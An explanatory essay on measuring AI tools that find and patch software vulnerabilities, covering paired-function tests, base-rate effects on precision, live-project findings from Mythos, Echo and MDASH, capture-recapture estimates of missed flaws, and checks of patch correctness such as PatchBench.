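Both results depend partly on the method. When developers could have fixed a flaw either in a function or in its caller, the researchers counted only the called function as vulnerable, and such a flaw depends on the caller almost by definition. As for the 82 secure functions, much C code becomes unsafe if an imagined caller passes a null pointer, but that is little evidence of how often real callers do. An experienced reviewer who sees a missing check can still make a good guess about whether the function is vulnerable, based on what programs are usually like. But a test that rewards such guesses will also reward guesses based on cruder clues.

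Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, so it had no information about the order or structure of the code. Its F1 was 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published model scored 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, where the best scored 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, against 0.48 for the best. These results don't prove that the published models use the same clues, but they make a high score on BigVul or Devign poor evidence that a model understood the code.

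Supplying more code helps only if it includes the code that the flaw depends on. Lira and colleagues added the functions that the tested code calls, which could reveal flaws that depend on those functions but not flaws that depend on a caller's arguments.

### Sparing the model the search

Whoever selects the vulnerable code for a tool to examine has already done part of the detection. A dispute over this point followed Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model first released only to selected companies and open-source developers. Anthropic described previously unknown flaws that the model had found, including one in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

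The security company AISLE reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that it isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models it tried detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each piece of text). Critics of Anthropic widely cited the result as a sign that Mythos was nothing special.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* that isolating the code could explain most of the small models' success. Finding a bug among a million lines is a different task from finding one in a few lines that certainly contain it. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the models also received a description of the vulnerability and other hints.

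Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* varied how much help the models got. No model found the flaw when given the whole file. They came closer when given only the vulnerable function, but none reliably named the right problem. Semgrep argues that models did find the flaw reliably when the prompt described how it works, and says that AISLE's prompts did this. Semgrep sells a code scanner and AISLE builds AI security tools, so neither is neutral. Still, their results are compatible if the description supplied much of the answer.

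AISLE's test supports a narrower claim, that a small model can follow the reasoning behind a serious flaw once something else has located it. This is useful to anyone who wants to build a cheap scanner with a separate search stage, but the test can't show what the small models would have found by themselves.

AISLE then built such a scanner, called nano-analyzer. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, including with models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters, and that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed new bugs it had found. The blogger clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, along with 30 false positives. An added stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the reported code cut the false positives to five and kept the real flaw.

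If the known flaw is the only correct report, precision rose from about 3 percent (1 in 31) to about 17 percent (1 in 6). Clearbluejar already knew the right answer when adding the stage, so the stage needs a test on other flaws. The false positives are the more important finding, because a test on one isolated, vulnerable function cannot produce them.

### Asking about the fixed version too

A paired test checks for false alarms by showing the model each function twice, once with the flaw and once after the fix, in separate requests. To pass, the model must flag the first version and clear the second. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran such tests on 68 models. They tested seven commercial or large open models on six sets of C and C++ pairs, and 61 smaller open models on one of those sets, a sample of 1,000 pairs.

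Each pair has four possible outcomes. Cichoń and Dmitruk define a null model to show what a model could score without understanding the code. It flags each function with probability p, whether or not the function has the flaw. Its two answers are independent, so the probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of the two answers.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Probability under the null model |
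|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct | flagged | cleared | p(1 − p) |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | p² |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared | (1 − p)² |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged | p(1 − p) |

The null model gets as many pairs exactly right as exactly backwards, so the pair-correct rate minus the reversed rate is zero for every p. Cichoń and Dmitruk call this difference the net score.

F1 behaves differently. Suppose there are n pairs and the evaluator treats them as 2n separate functions. The null model flags pn vulnerable functions and pn fixed ones, so half its reports are right and precision is 0.5. It finds a share p of the flaws, so recall is p. Then

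F1 = 2 × 0.5 × p ÷ (0.5 + p) = 2p ÷ (1 + 2p)

The F1 of a null model that flags functions at random rises steadily with p, the probability that it flags each one. A model that flags half of all functions has an F1 of 0.50 and gets 25 percent of pairs right. One that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 and gets no pair right, yet an evaluator who looked only at F1 would prefer it. Adding an equal number of fixed functions reduces the reward for always answering "vulnerable" from the 1.0 possible under Lira and colleagues' scoring, but doesn't remove it.

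Real models show the same pattern. These are five of the seven larger models' results on the 1,000-pair draw, with a constant answer for comparison:

| Model | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.111 | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.672 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.271 | 0.019 | 0.628 |
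| Qwen3-8B | 0.207 | 0.443 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.102 | 0.411 | 0.453 | 0.034 | 0.524 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.667 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, but it barely beats the constant answer. Grok 4.3 ties with the constant answer on F1, although it gets more than twice as many pairs right as GPT-5.2. Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5.2 get about the same share of pairs right, but their F1 scores differ by 15 points because Qwen3-Coder tends to clear both versions in a pair, while GPT-5.2 tends to flag both.

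Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the both-flagged rate and +0.16 with the pair-correct rate (interval −0.16 to +0.46). The interval is probably too narrow, because the same seven models appear in every set. The +0.86 correlation is partly arithmetic, since F1 necessarily rises with the flagging rate when models barely distinguish the two versions. A model that distinguished them well would have an F1 far above 0.67, and the problem would shrink.

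The same gap appears in older results that Cichoń and Dmitruk collected. On the benchmark JitVul, GPT-4o had an F1 of about 66 percent but got 1 percent of pairs right.

The pair-correct rate can mislead too, because it ignores how many pairs a model gets backwards. A fair coin gets 25 percent of pairs right, which is more than 65 of the 68 models do, but this doesn't show that those models are worse than a coin. GPT-5.2 got 111 pairs right and 19 backwards, while a coin would get about 250 of each. The net score accounts for both counts. It also puts Claude Opus 4.8 (0.158) above the much smaller Qwen3-8B (0.095), although Qwen3-8B has more correct pairs.

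For 37 of the 68 models, the 95 percent interval for the net score included zero. Yet these models weren't answering at random. Of the 68 models, 64 gave the two versions of a function the same verdict more often than they would have if their answers were independent. Their verdicts seem to depend mostly on the code that both versions share, which is most of the function, and only a little on the few lines of the fix.

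It is unclear whether anyone could do much better on these pairs. Some flaws depend on callers that the model never sees, and Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure how well people do. About three quarters of the 5,705 pairs in their full collection also have labels inferred from commits, with the weaknesses already described. Without extra training, one system got 64 percent of the pairs right on the PrimeVul benchmark, while the next best result is about 22 percent. The system uses several agents and first writes a description of how the code should behave.

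Pairs also allow shortcuts. A fix usually adds a check, so the fixed version is longer in 87.5 percent of pairs, and a rule that labels the shorter version vulnerable would do very well when given both. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing its input. On pairs of nearly equal length, the classifier ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one with a median success rate of 78 percent. The median fell to 55 percent, close to chance, on pairs where the fix had removed code. The classifier may mostly have learned to recognise added checks.

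### When most code is harmless

Half of the functions in a paired test are vulnerable. Real programs contain a much higher proportion of harmless code, so a tool's precision is lower on them, as it is on hardened programs.

Take a tool with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, meaning that it flags one in ten harmless functions. In a test of 1,000 functions, half of them flawed, it finds 400 flaws and raises 50 false alarms. Precision is 400 ÷ 450, or 0.89. If only 1 percent of the functions are flawed, it finds 8 of the 10 flaws and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. Precision is 8 ÷ 107, or 0.07. In general, if a share b of the functions is flawed,

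precision = recall × b ÷ (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

The same tool's F1 falls from 0.84 in the first test to 0.14 in the second. To reach a precision of even 0.5 in the second test, the tool would have to lower its false-positive rate from 10 percent to about 0.8 percent.

Real datasets differ this much. According to Risse and colleagues, 47.9 percent of Devign's functions are labeled vulnerable, but only 4.5 percent of BigVul's are. If the labels were all correct, this imaginary tool would have a precision of 0.88 on Devign and 0.27 on BigVul. A reader comparing the two figures might think the tool handles BigVul's programs badly.

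GPT-5.2's paired results correspond to a recall of 93 percent and a false-positive rate of 84 percent. If 1 function in 100 were flawed, its precision would be about 1 percent. Its precision on ordinary code would probably be higher, because patched functions tend to look more suspicious than ordinary ones. Paired tests are good for checking whether a model notices a fix, but they don't measure its false-positive rate on ordinary code.

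The term "false-positive rate" also causes confusion. Here it means the share of harmless items that a tool flags. The Bandit study uses it for the share of an agent's reports that were wrong, which most authors call the false discovery rate (1 minus precision). The same tool can have a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false discovery rate of 93 percent on the same code, as in the example where 1 percent of functions are flawed.

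### From single functions to whole projects

The first version of *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (January 2026) compared five LLM-based detectors with two conventional code analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, on entire projects. The researchers measured recall on 222 known flaws in C, C++ and Java. They didn't calculate precision on that code, because nobody had labelled the rest of it. Instead they ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects and inspected 385 of the warnings by hand.

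The LLM-based tools had an average recall of 21 percent on the C and C++ flaws and 34 percent on the Java ones. The C and C++ average combines two tools that had very different results on the same 64 flaws. RepoAudit found 27 of them, a recall of 42 percent, and KNighter found none.

Many tools trace data from a source, where something risky begins, to a sink, where it does harm. The researchers also gave RepoAudit the exact sources and sinks of the known flaws, but used its default settings on the 24 current projects. Its recall and false alarms were therefore measured under different configurations, and a user who knows nothing about the flaws in advance can expect lower recall.

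CodeQL found none of the 64 flaws, and it missed 62 of them because its rules did not match the project's own functions. The Linux kernel, for example, allocates memory for network packets with a function called dev_alloc_skb, while CodeQL's standard rules look for common functions such as malloc. When a later version of the study gave several tools the projects' own memory functions, CodeQL's recall on memory leaks rose by 50 percentage points, and the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code reached 90 and 96 percent. Low recall can therefore reflect a lack of information about the project, just as AISLE's high hit rate reflected how much the prompts revealed.

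To measure false alarms, two of the researchers inspected up to ten warnings per tool and project. In the January version, even the best-performing tool, CodeQL, had an average false discovery rate of 85.3 percent on the C and C++ projects, where 29 of its 34 inspected warnings were wrong.

The sampling rule affects the estimated false discovery rate. CodeQL issued 6,774 warnings on those projects, 6,345 of them on the multimedia program gpac. Six of the ten inspected gpac warnings were wrong. Weighting each project by its number of warnings lowers the estimate from 85 to 62 percent, but the lower figure depends almost entirely on those ten warnings. In the later version, 76 percent of 300 gpac warnings were wrong, which raises the weighted estimate to about 77 percent. The weighted figure is the better description of all the warnings CodeQL produced, while the unweighted one is better for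 a typical warning in the inspected sample.

The later version has 265 known flaws and also adds Codex, running on GPT-5.4, and Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Codex found 64 percent of the 155 Java flaws, and Claude Code found 82 percent. Of the 49 path traversals among these flaws, Codex found 37 and issued 63 warnings. IRIS, a specialised detector running on the older GPT-4, found 24 and issued 381 warnings. With GPT-5.4, IRIS issued 305 warnings and found 23 of the flaws. The low January averages therefore describe particular tools of that time, and a newer model inside the same tool was not enough to raise them.

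On the 24 current projects, Codex produced 44 warnings, of which 9 were judged false. Claude Code produced 131, of which 103 were judged false. Codex itself first labelled all 6,442 sampled warnings, including its own. A model checking its own report may well repeat the mistake it made the first time. The researchers then reviewed 621 of the labels and found 94 percent correct. They sampled up to five true and five false positives per tool and project, which should have covered all of Codex's few warnings. This review makes it less likely that Codex seriously favoured itself, provided the reviewers judged each warning before seeing its label.

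## Scoring new findings in live projects

An evaluator can work without an answer key by running a tool on the current version of a program and checking what it reports. A live finding is a reported flaw in current code for which nobody had recorded an answer beforehand. A model can't have memorized a description that didn't exist, so live findings avoid much of the contamination that weakens tests on old CVEs. Evaluators still have to check that each finding is new. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 18 flaws that had already been patched when Anthropic reported them.

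Scoring a tool on live findings leaves its recall unknown. If it finds 12 real flaws in a program, those might be all of the program's flaws or a tenth of them. This is why *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* measured recall on known flaws and used live projects only to study false alarms. Precision is easier to measure because people can check the reports, but it still depends on how many flaws the code contains.

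### From raw output to a count

Suppose the company from the earlier sections runs its tool on the current versions of its five projects and gets 200 warnings. The company needs several more steps to determine how many flaws the tool found.

The company first removes duplicates, which requires a rule for when two warnings describe the same flaw. If one missing length check lets three functions overflow, the company could count one flaw or three. It then checks reachability, meaning whether an attacker's input can get to the flawed code. Next, it tries to reproduce the flaw with a proof of concept (PoC).

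A working PoC may not show that an attacker could exploit the flaw. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the open-source maintainer who blogs as defnull describes a report about a function that doesn't handle malformed text. The PoC called this internal function directly, bypassing its usual safeguards, and the report never showed how an attacker could do the same from outside.

Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. Among the Anthropic findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated as of September 2026, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. Finally, the maintainers decide whether to accept the report, write a fix and release it. The company could truthfully announce the number of findings at any of these steps, and the number at the first step might be twenty times the number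 at the last.

### Echo's three models

In November 2026 the security company Echo published a test of three models on three open-source projects, two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which carries Echo's press release, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 all had the same scaffold and validation process. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo withheld the projects' names because it was still disclosing the flaws to the maintainers.

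The three models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeated reports, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives, which left 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

The 121 findings are only "potential" because Echo tried to exploit only some of them. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, gives the results for the 55 that the models had rated High or Critical. Of these, 31 were confirmed at High severity, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 did not work.

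| Echo's count | Number |
|---|---:|
| Raw findings | 446 |
| Distinct potential issues after filtering | 121 |
| Rated High or Critical by the models | 55 |
| Exploit worked | 42 |
| Exploit worked and severity held up | 31 |

According to the press release, 26 percent of the findings (31 of 121) held up as High or Critical. But the models had not rated 66 of those findings as severe in the first place. Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, told Smith that 56 percent (31 of the remaining 55) is the fairer measure, and it is the right one for judging the models' severity ratings.

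GLM-5.3, one of the three models under test, wrote the exploits that Echo used to validate all the models' findings. Echo rated it the least reliable of them at judging what an attacker could exploit. A weak exploit writer will leave some real flaws unconfirmed, and it might do better on flaws it found itself. Some of the 13 findings that failed validation may therefore be real. The 31 that passed are better evidence, as long as the exploits attack the libraries as a real attacker could.

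The low overlap may reflect lasting differences between the models or accidents of a single run, since Echo ran each model once per project. For example, Saggie reports that only Mythos found a flaw in the JavaScript package that lets 512 bytes of bad input crash a service. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack. The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws, and for most models the three runs together found substantially more flaws than a single run (PentesterLab, 2026). Two runs of Mythos might therefore also have produced rather different lists, and Echo would need repeated runs to separate variation between runs from differences between models.

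Echo sells a product that searches for flaws with several models at once, so it has a commercial interest in finding low overlap between models. All three models flagged the same eight issues before filtering, but only one of those issues survived, so agreement between models should not be treated as proof of a flaw.

### Reports and fixes

GitHub and Microsoft counted their findings much later in the process. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that a pilot with Microsoft's MDASH system turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026).

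One of Microsoft's security models did the first scan, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked the rest by hand. They spent about two days on each project and proposed a fix for each flaw they reported. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

Duplicates account for part of the drop from thousands to 99, so the drop is not an error rate. The 56 percent fix rate depends on the scanner, but also on the work of seven experts, the proposed fixes, and the choice of projects, which all receive money from a GitHub security fund. Another Microsoft team used MDASH on the Linux kernel. In *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, Zhang (2026) counts 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs from the 59 reports.

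Anthropic's figures are much larger. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models find in open-source software. The counts below are from November 2 and May 22, as given in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| Step | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
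| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A row can include findings that are not in the row above. Of the 5,087 reports in November, only 1,862 came through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

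The dashboard comes with a public ledger of 7,349 findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity points out that the ledger lists only 217 of these as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn, and he calls the result "a staggering failure". (Glasswing is the project under which Anthropic first gave outsiders access to Mythos.)

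Part of this criticism rests on a misreading. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and found that Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws, of which only 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck also says that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between September and November, but the dashboard's figure rose from 421, which Garrity himself quoted in September, to 629 over about the same period.

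Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore evidence of poor deduplication, rather than a sign that findings wait so long that other people discover them first, as VulnCheck believes. Anthropic noticed the duplicates only after it had reported many of them. When it stopped counting them and some withdrawn findings in November, its totals for reported and acknowledged flaws fell.

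VulnCheck has better reason to doubt the "true positive rate" of 94.2 percent. The firms judged 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid, but they reviewed only about 17 percent of the candidates. Anthropic says it prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so those reviewed may not be typical. It also counts a finding as a true positive even if the flaw was already known or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Anthropic discloses all this and calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower guide to impact.

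The share of flaws that maintainers have patched depends on the denominator. The 629 patches are 1.7 percent of all candidates but 12 percent of the reports sent to maintainers. Only the second figure reflects how maintainers respond, since they can't be expected to act on findings they haven't received. That figure will probably rise, because many of the reports are recent.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

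Recall on live code is unknown, but the overlap between the findings of several searches gives some indication of it. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate species richness, the number of species in an area, including those nobody has seen. A survey has probably missed many species if most of those it found turned up only once, and few if every one turned up repeatedly.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies these methods to fuzzing. Each generated input corresponds to one sampled animal, and a species can be any behaviour of interest, such as reaching a certain line of code or triggering a certain bug. Böhme hypothesises that the rare species a fuzzer has found carry information about the species it hasn't found.

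A common estimator, Chao2, needs only the number of samples in which each species appeared. For Echo's data, each model can serve as one sample and each issue as one species. With m samples, S_obs species seen in total, Q₁ seen in exactly one sample and Q₂ in exactly two,

estimate = S_obs + ((m − 1) ÷ m) × Q₁² ÷ (2 × Q₂)

Echo's counts give

121 + (2/3) × 100² ÷ (2 × 20) ≈ 288

The estimate implies that there are about 167 issues that none of the three models found. Together, the models would have found 42 percent of the total. Each model found about 48 issues on average, which would be a recall of 17 percent.

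The formula follows from a simple model of the search. Suppose there are S issues, and each of three models finds any given issue with the same probability p, independently of the other two. The expected numbers are

- missed by all three: Q₀ = S(1 − p)³
- found by exactly one: Q₁ = 3Sp(1 − p)²
- found by exactly two: Q₂ = 3Sp²(1 − p)

Dividing Q₁² by 2Q₂ gives 1.5 × S(1 − p)³, and two thirds of that is Q₀.

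The figure of 288 is only an illustration, because Echo's test doesn't meet these conditions well. Some flaws are surely easier to find than others, so models will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. Specialization has the opposite effect. If each model found every flaw of a different kind and no other flaws, there would be no overlap and the estimate would be enormous, even with nothing left to find.

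Echo also had only three samples, one run from each of three different models, whereas a fuzzer can draw millions of inputs from the same process. Even if every assumption held, the usual formula for the estimator's error would give a 95 percent interval of roughly 213 to 423. The estimate would also cover only flaws that models like these could find with Echo's scaffold, because the overlap between their findings gives no information about flaws that no such model can recognize.

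False findings inflate the estimate more than they inflate the count. Different models probably make different mistakes, so most false findings will be issues that only one model reported, and the formula squares the number of such issues. In Echo's exploit tests, 13 of 55 findings (24 percent) failed. If 24 of the 100 single-model issues were false and all the others were real, the count would fall from 121 to 97, but the estimate would fall from 288 to 193.

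Deduplication errors have a similar effect. Suppose Echo counted ten pairs of single-model issues as separate when each pair was one flaw described by two models. Correcting this would leave 111 issues, 80 found by one model and 30 by two, and the estimate would drop to 182.

Echo could test the estimate by running another model. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate from the species seen so far to those that further testing should reveal. The version of that calculation for Chao2 predicts that a fourth model would add

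Q₀ × Q₁ ÷ (m × Q₀ + Q₁) = 167 × 100 ÷ (3 × 167 + 100) ≈ 28

new issues. If it added only five, or as many as 80, the assumptions would be in serious doubt.

### Acceptance by maintainers

A maintainer's acceptance of a report is a useful outside criterion for whether the problem is real. Maintainers don't sell the tool, and they know which inputs the program trusts and how people deploy it, which a PoC alone may not reveal.

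A maintainer's verdict on a finding can differ sharply from a vendor's own checks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 published by early November, he judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, while nine still awaited a verdict. The acceptance rate so far is 24 percent (6 of the 25 decided reports). Once the nine open cases are decided, the rate for all 34 will be between 18 and 44 percent.

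VulnCheck sees this as another reason to doubt the 94.2 percent, but two differences weaken the comparison. The 94.2 percent describes findings that outside firms had reviewed, whereas VulnCheck attributes the curl reports to Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to maintainers for them to check. Precision should also be lower on a hardened program such as curl.

Maintainers' workload affects acceptance too. An ImageMagick maintainer in the GitHub pilot said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report. At that rate, reading Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take about 2,500 to 5,100 hours, not counting the time to write fixes. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is also "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

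A report without a reply may still be waiting in a queue. The share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91 percent in May to 71 percent in November. The later reports might be worse, but there are also more of them, and maintainers have had less time to answer them. An evaluator should count unanswered reports separately and set a waiting period in advance, such as 90 days.

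Some maintainers are also changing how they treat reports. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that maintainers used to owe outside researchers a quick reply because they offered scarce knowledge and kept it confidential. Valsorda thinks this special treatment may be over now that anyone can run an LLM on the same code. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues since October 26. An evaluator who counts private reports would see fewer of them after that date even if the tool being evaluated had not changed.

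Reporters and maintainers also have different incentives. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) observes that the contributor may get the credit or the CVE while the maintainer is left with the work. Reporters gain from having a bug classed as a vulnerability, and a maintainer can often save time by fixing it quietly as an ordinary bug. Anthropic leaves the decision to publish an advisory to maintainers, and some have released a fix without one, so a count of CVEs will miss real flaws. A count of fixes can overstate the number of real flaws, because maintainers also fix harmless bugs.

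Sometimes a reporter and a maintainer both understand the code and still disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. For example, defnull received a report that an attacker who already had the secret signing key could forge a signed cookie and run code on a server. The attack would work, but defnull regards the stolen key as the actual breach, and protecting it is not the library's job. Anthropic's rate would include such a finding if a reviewing firm called it real, even if the maintainer then declined to fix it. If evaluators record the reason for each rejection, readers can tell nonexistent bugs from real ones that the maintainers consider out of scope.

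## Scoring patches

Many tools now suggest patches for the flaws they report. Patches are harder to score than detections because a flaw can have more than one correct fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed from the developers' own code. An evaluator who accepted only copies of the developers' patches would have failed all 45.

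Evaluators therefore run the patched program to find out whether the patch is semantically correct, meaning that it removes the flaw and keeps the program's intended behaviour. Each of the usual checks covers only part of this.

| Check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles | Whether the patch is valid code | Whether it does anything about the flaw |
| The PoC no longer crashes the program | Whether the patch stops one known input | Other inputs that trigger the same flaw |
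| Related crashing inputs no longer crash it | Whether the patch stops similar inputs | Inputs nobody generated, and harm without a crash |
| Tests pass | Whether tested features still work | Everything the tests leave out |
| Harmless inputs give the same output as a reference fix | Whether normal use is unaffected | Inputs outside the sample, and mistakes in the reference fix |
| An expert accepts the patch | Whether it repairs the cause in a way that suits the project | Whatever the expert overlooks or doesn't know |

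### From compiling to passing the tests

Whether a patch compiles is a weak test of whether it works. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a Gemini model write 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities. About 87 percent compiled, but only 25 percent also blocked the exploit and passed the project's tests. Another 10 percent passed the tests but left the program exploitable, so a company that relied on its test suite alone would have shipped them.

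In the PoC check, a program may fail to crash only because it didn't start or the test ran out of time. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) records such runs as inconclusive, so that a broken test setup isn't mistaken for a good patch. Some flaws also take several attempts to trigger. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of a US government competition for automatic security tools, describes a flaw that crashes the Linux component systemd only on the second run. A checker that ran this PoC once would pass the unpatched program.

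Even a reliable PoC check tests a patch against only one attack. Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system in which one agent writes a patch and another then attacks the patched program. They ran it on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. In 41 percent of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit for the same flaw after the patch had blocked the first one.

Human developers make this mistake too. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and an attacker could name a file `../escape.txt` to write it outside the target folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path starts with the folder's path. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also starts with `/tmp/x/target`, so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name begins with the target folder's name. The developers fixed this more than nine years later. Neither attack causes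 a crash, so a search for related crashing inputs would have missed both.

Tests check a different half of semantic correctness, and their value depends on whether they predate the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, whose `range()` function builds a list between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function treated a non-text value as text. The developers corrected how the function sorts its inputs. A more defensive patch could instead raise an error whenever either input isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the test the developers added with their fix catches this.

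Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs from 84 projects, each with a new test from the developers. Patches from Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the PoC for 90.2 percent of the bugs and passed the older tests for 94.6 percent, but passed the new tests for only 60.7 percent. About a third of the patches that stopped the PoC failed the new test. The older tests barely separate good patches from bad ones, since the vulnerable program usually passed them too.

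The paper also concludes that newer models improve faster at stopping the crash than at satisfying the developers. But in its own results, from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate on the new tests rose by 16.9 points, more than the 12.5-point rise in the PoC pass rate.

### A guard in the wrong place

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, to show how a patch can stop a crash without repairing its cause. mruby is a compact version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a script into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments in a function call separately, but if there are 15 or more, it must pack them into an array and pass the array.

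In one kind of assignment, a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two extra places. The compiler should therefore start packing arguments into an array at 13 ordinary arguments, but it used a limit of 14. A script with 13 ordinary arguments produced 15 unpacked ones. The virtual machine treated the count of 15 as a sign that the arguments were packed, so it used an ordinary value as the array's address. It then read memory it should not have accessed, and the sanitizer reported an error.

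The sanitizer's stack trace, a list of the functions active when the program crashed, pointed to the virtual machine. mruby's developers fixed the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the crash site that the value was an array. This stopped the PoC, which assigns a value to part of a string.

The agent's patch fails two of the stricter checks. The virtual machine reads arguments in several places and the agent guarded only one, so a similar assignment to part of an array still triggers the error. And if the script's first argument is an array, it passes the agent's check. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the script continues with the wrong values. Nothing crashes, so to catch this failure an evaluator would have to compare the output with that of a correctly patched program.

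### PatchBench's validation experiment

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 C and C++ patching tasks from 32 projects, to include this comparison. They discarded any flaw whose official patch didn't repair the cause. For each remaining flaw, they based a reference fix on the developers' patch and left out unrelated changes. They then fuzzed the vulnerable program along the PoC's path for ten minutes, and more broadly for another ten.

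Inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not the reference version counted as related crashing inputs, and inputs that crashed neither counted as harmless. The fuzzing along the PoC's path found a median of 33 related crashing inputs per flaw, and the broader fuzzing found 4.

A patch counted as a solution only if it stopped all the crashes, caused no new sanitizer errors on harmless inputs, produced the same final output as the reference version, and passed every project test that the reference version passed. An earlier benchmark, AutoPatchBench, compares the internal states of functions instead. Shen and colleagues point out that this can reject good patches, because two correct programs may reach the same result by different steps.

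They tested 11 agents. These are the results for seven of them, in percent of tasks, with the average for all 11:

| Agent and model | PoC stopped | All crashing inputs stopped | Behaviour preserved | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
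| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
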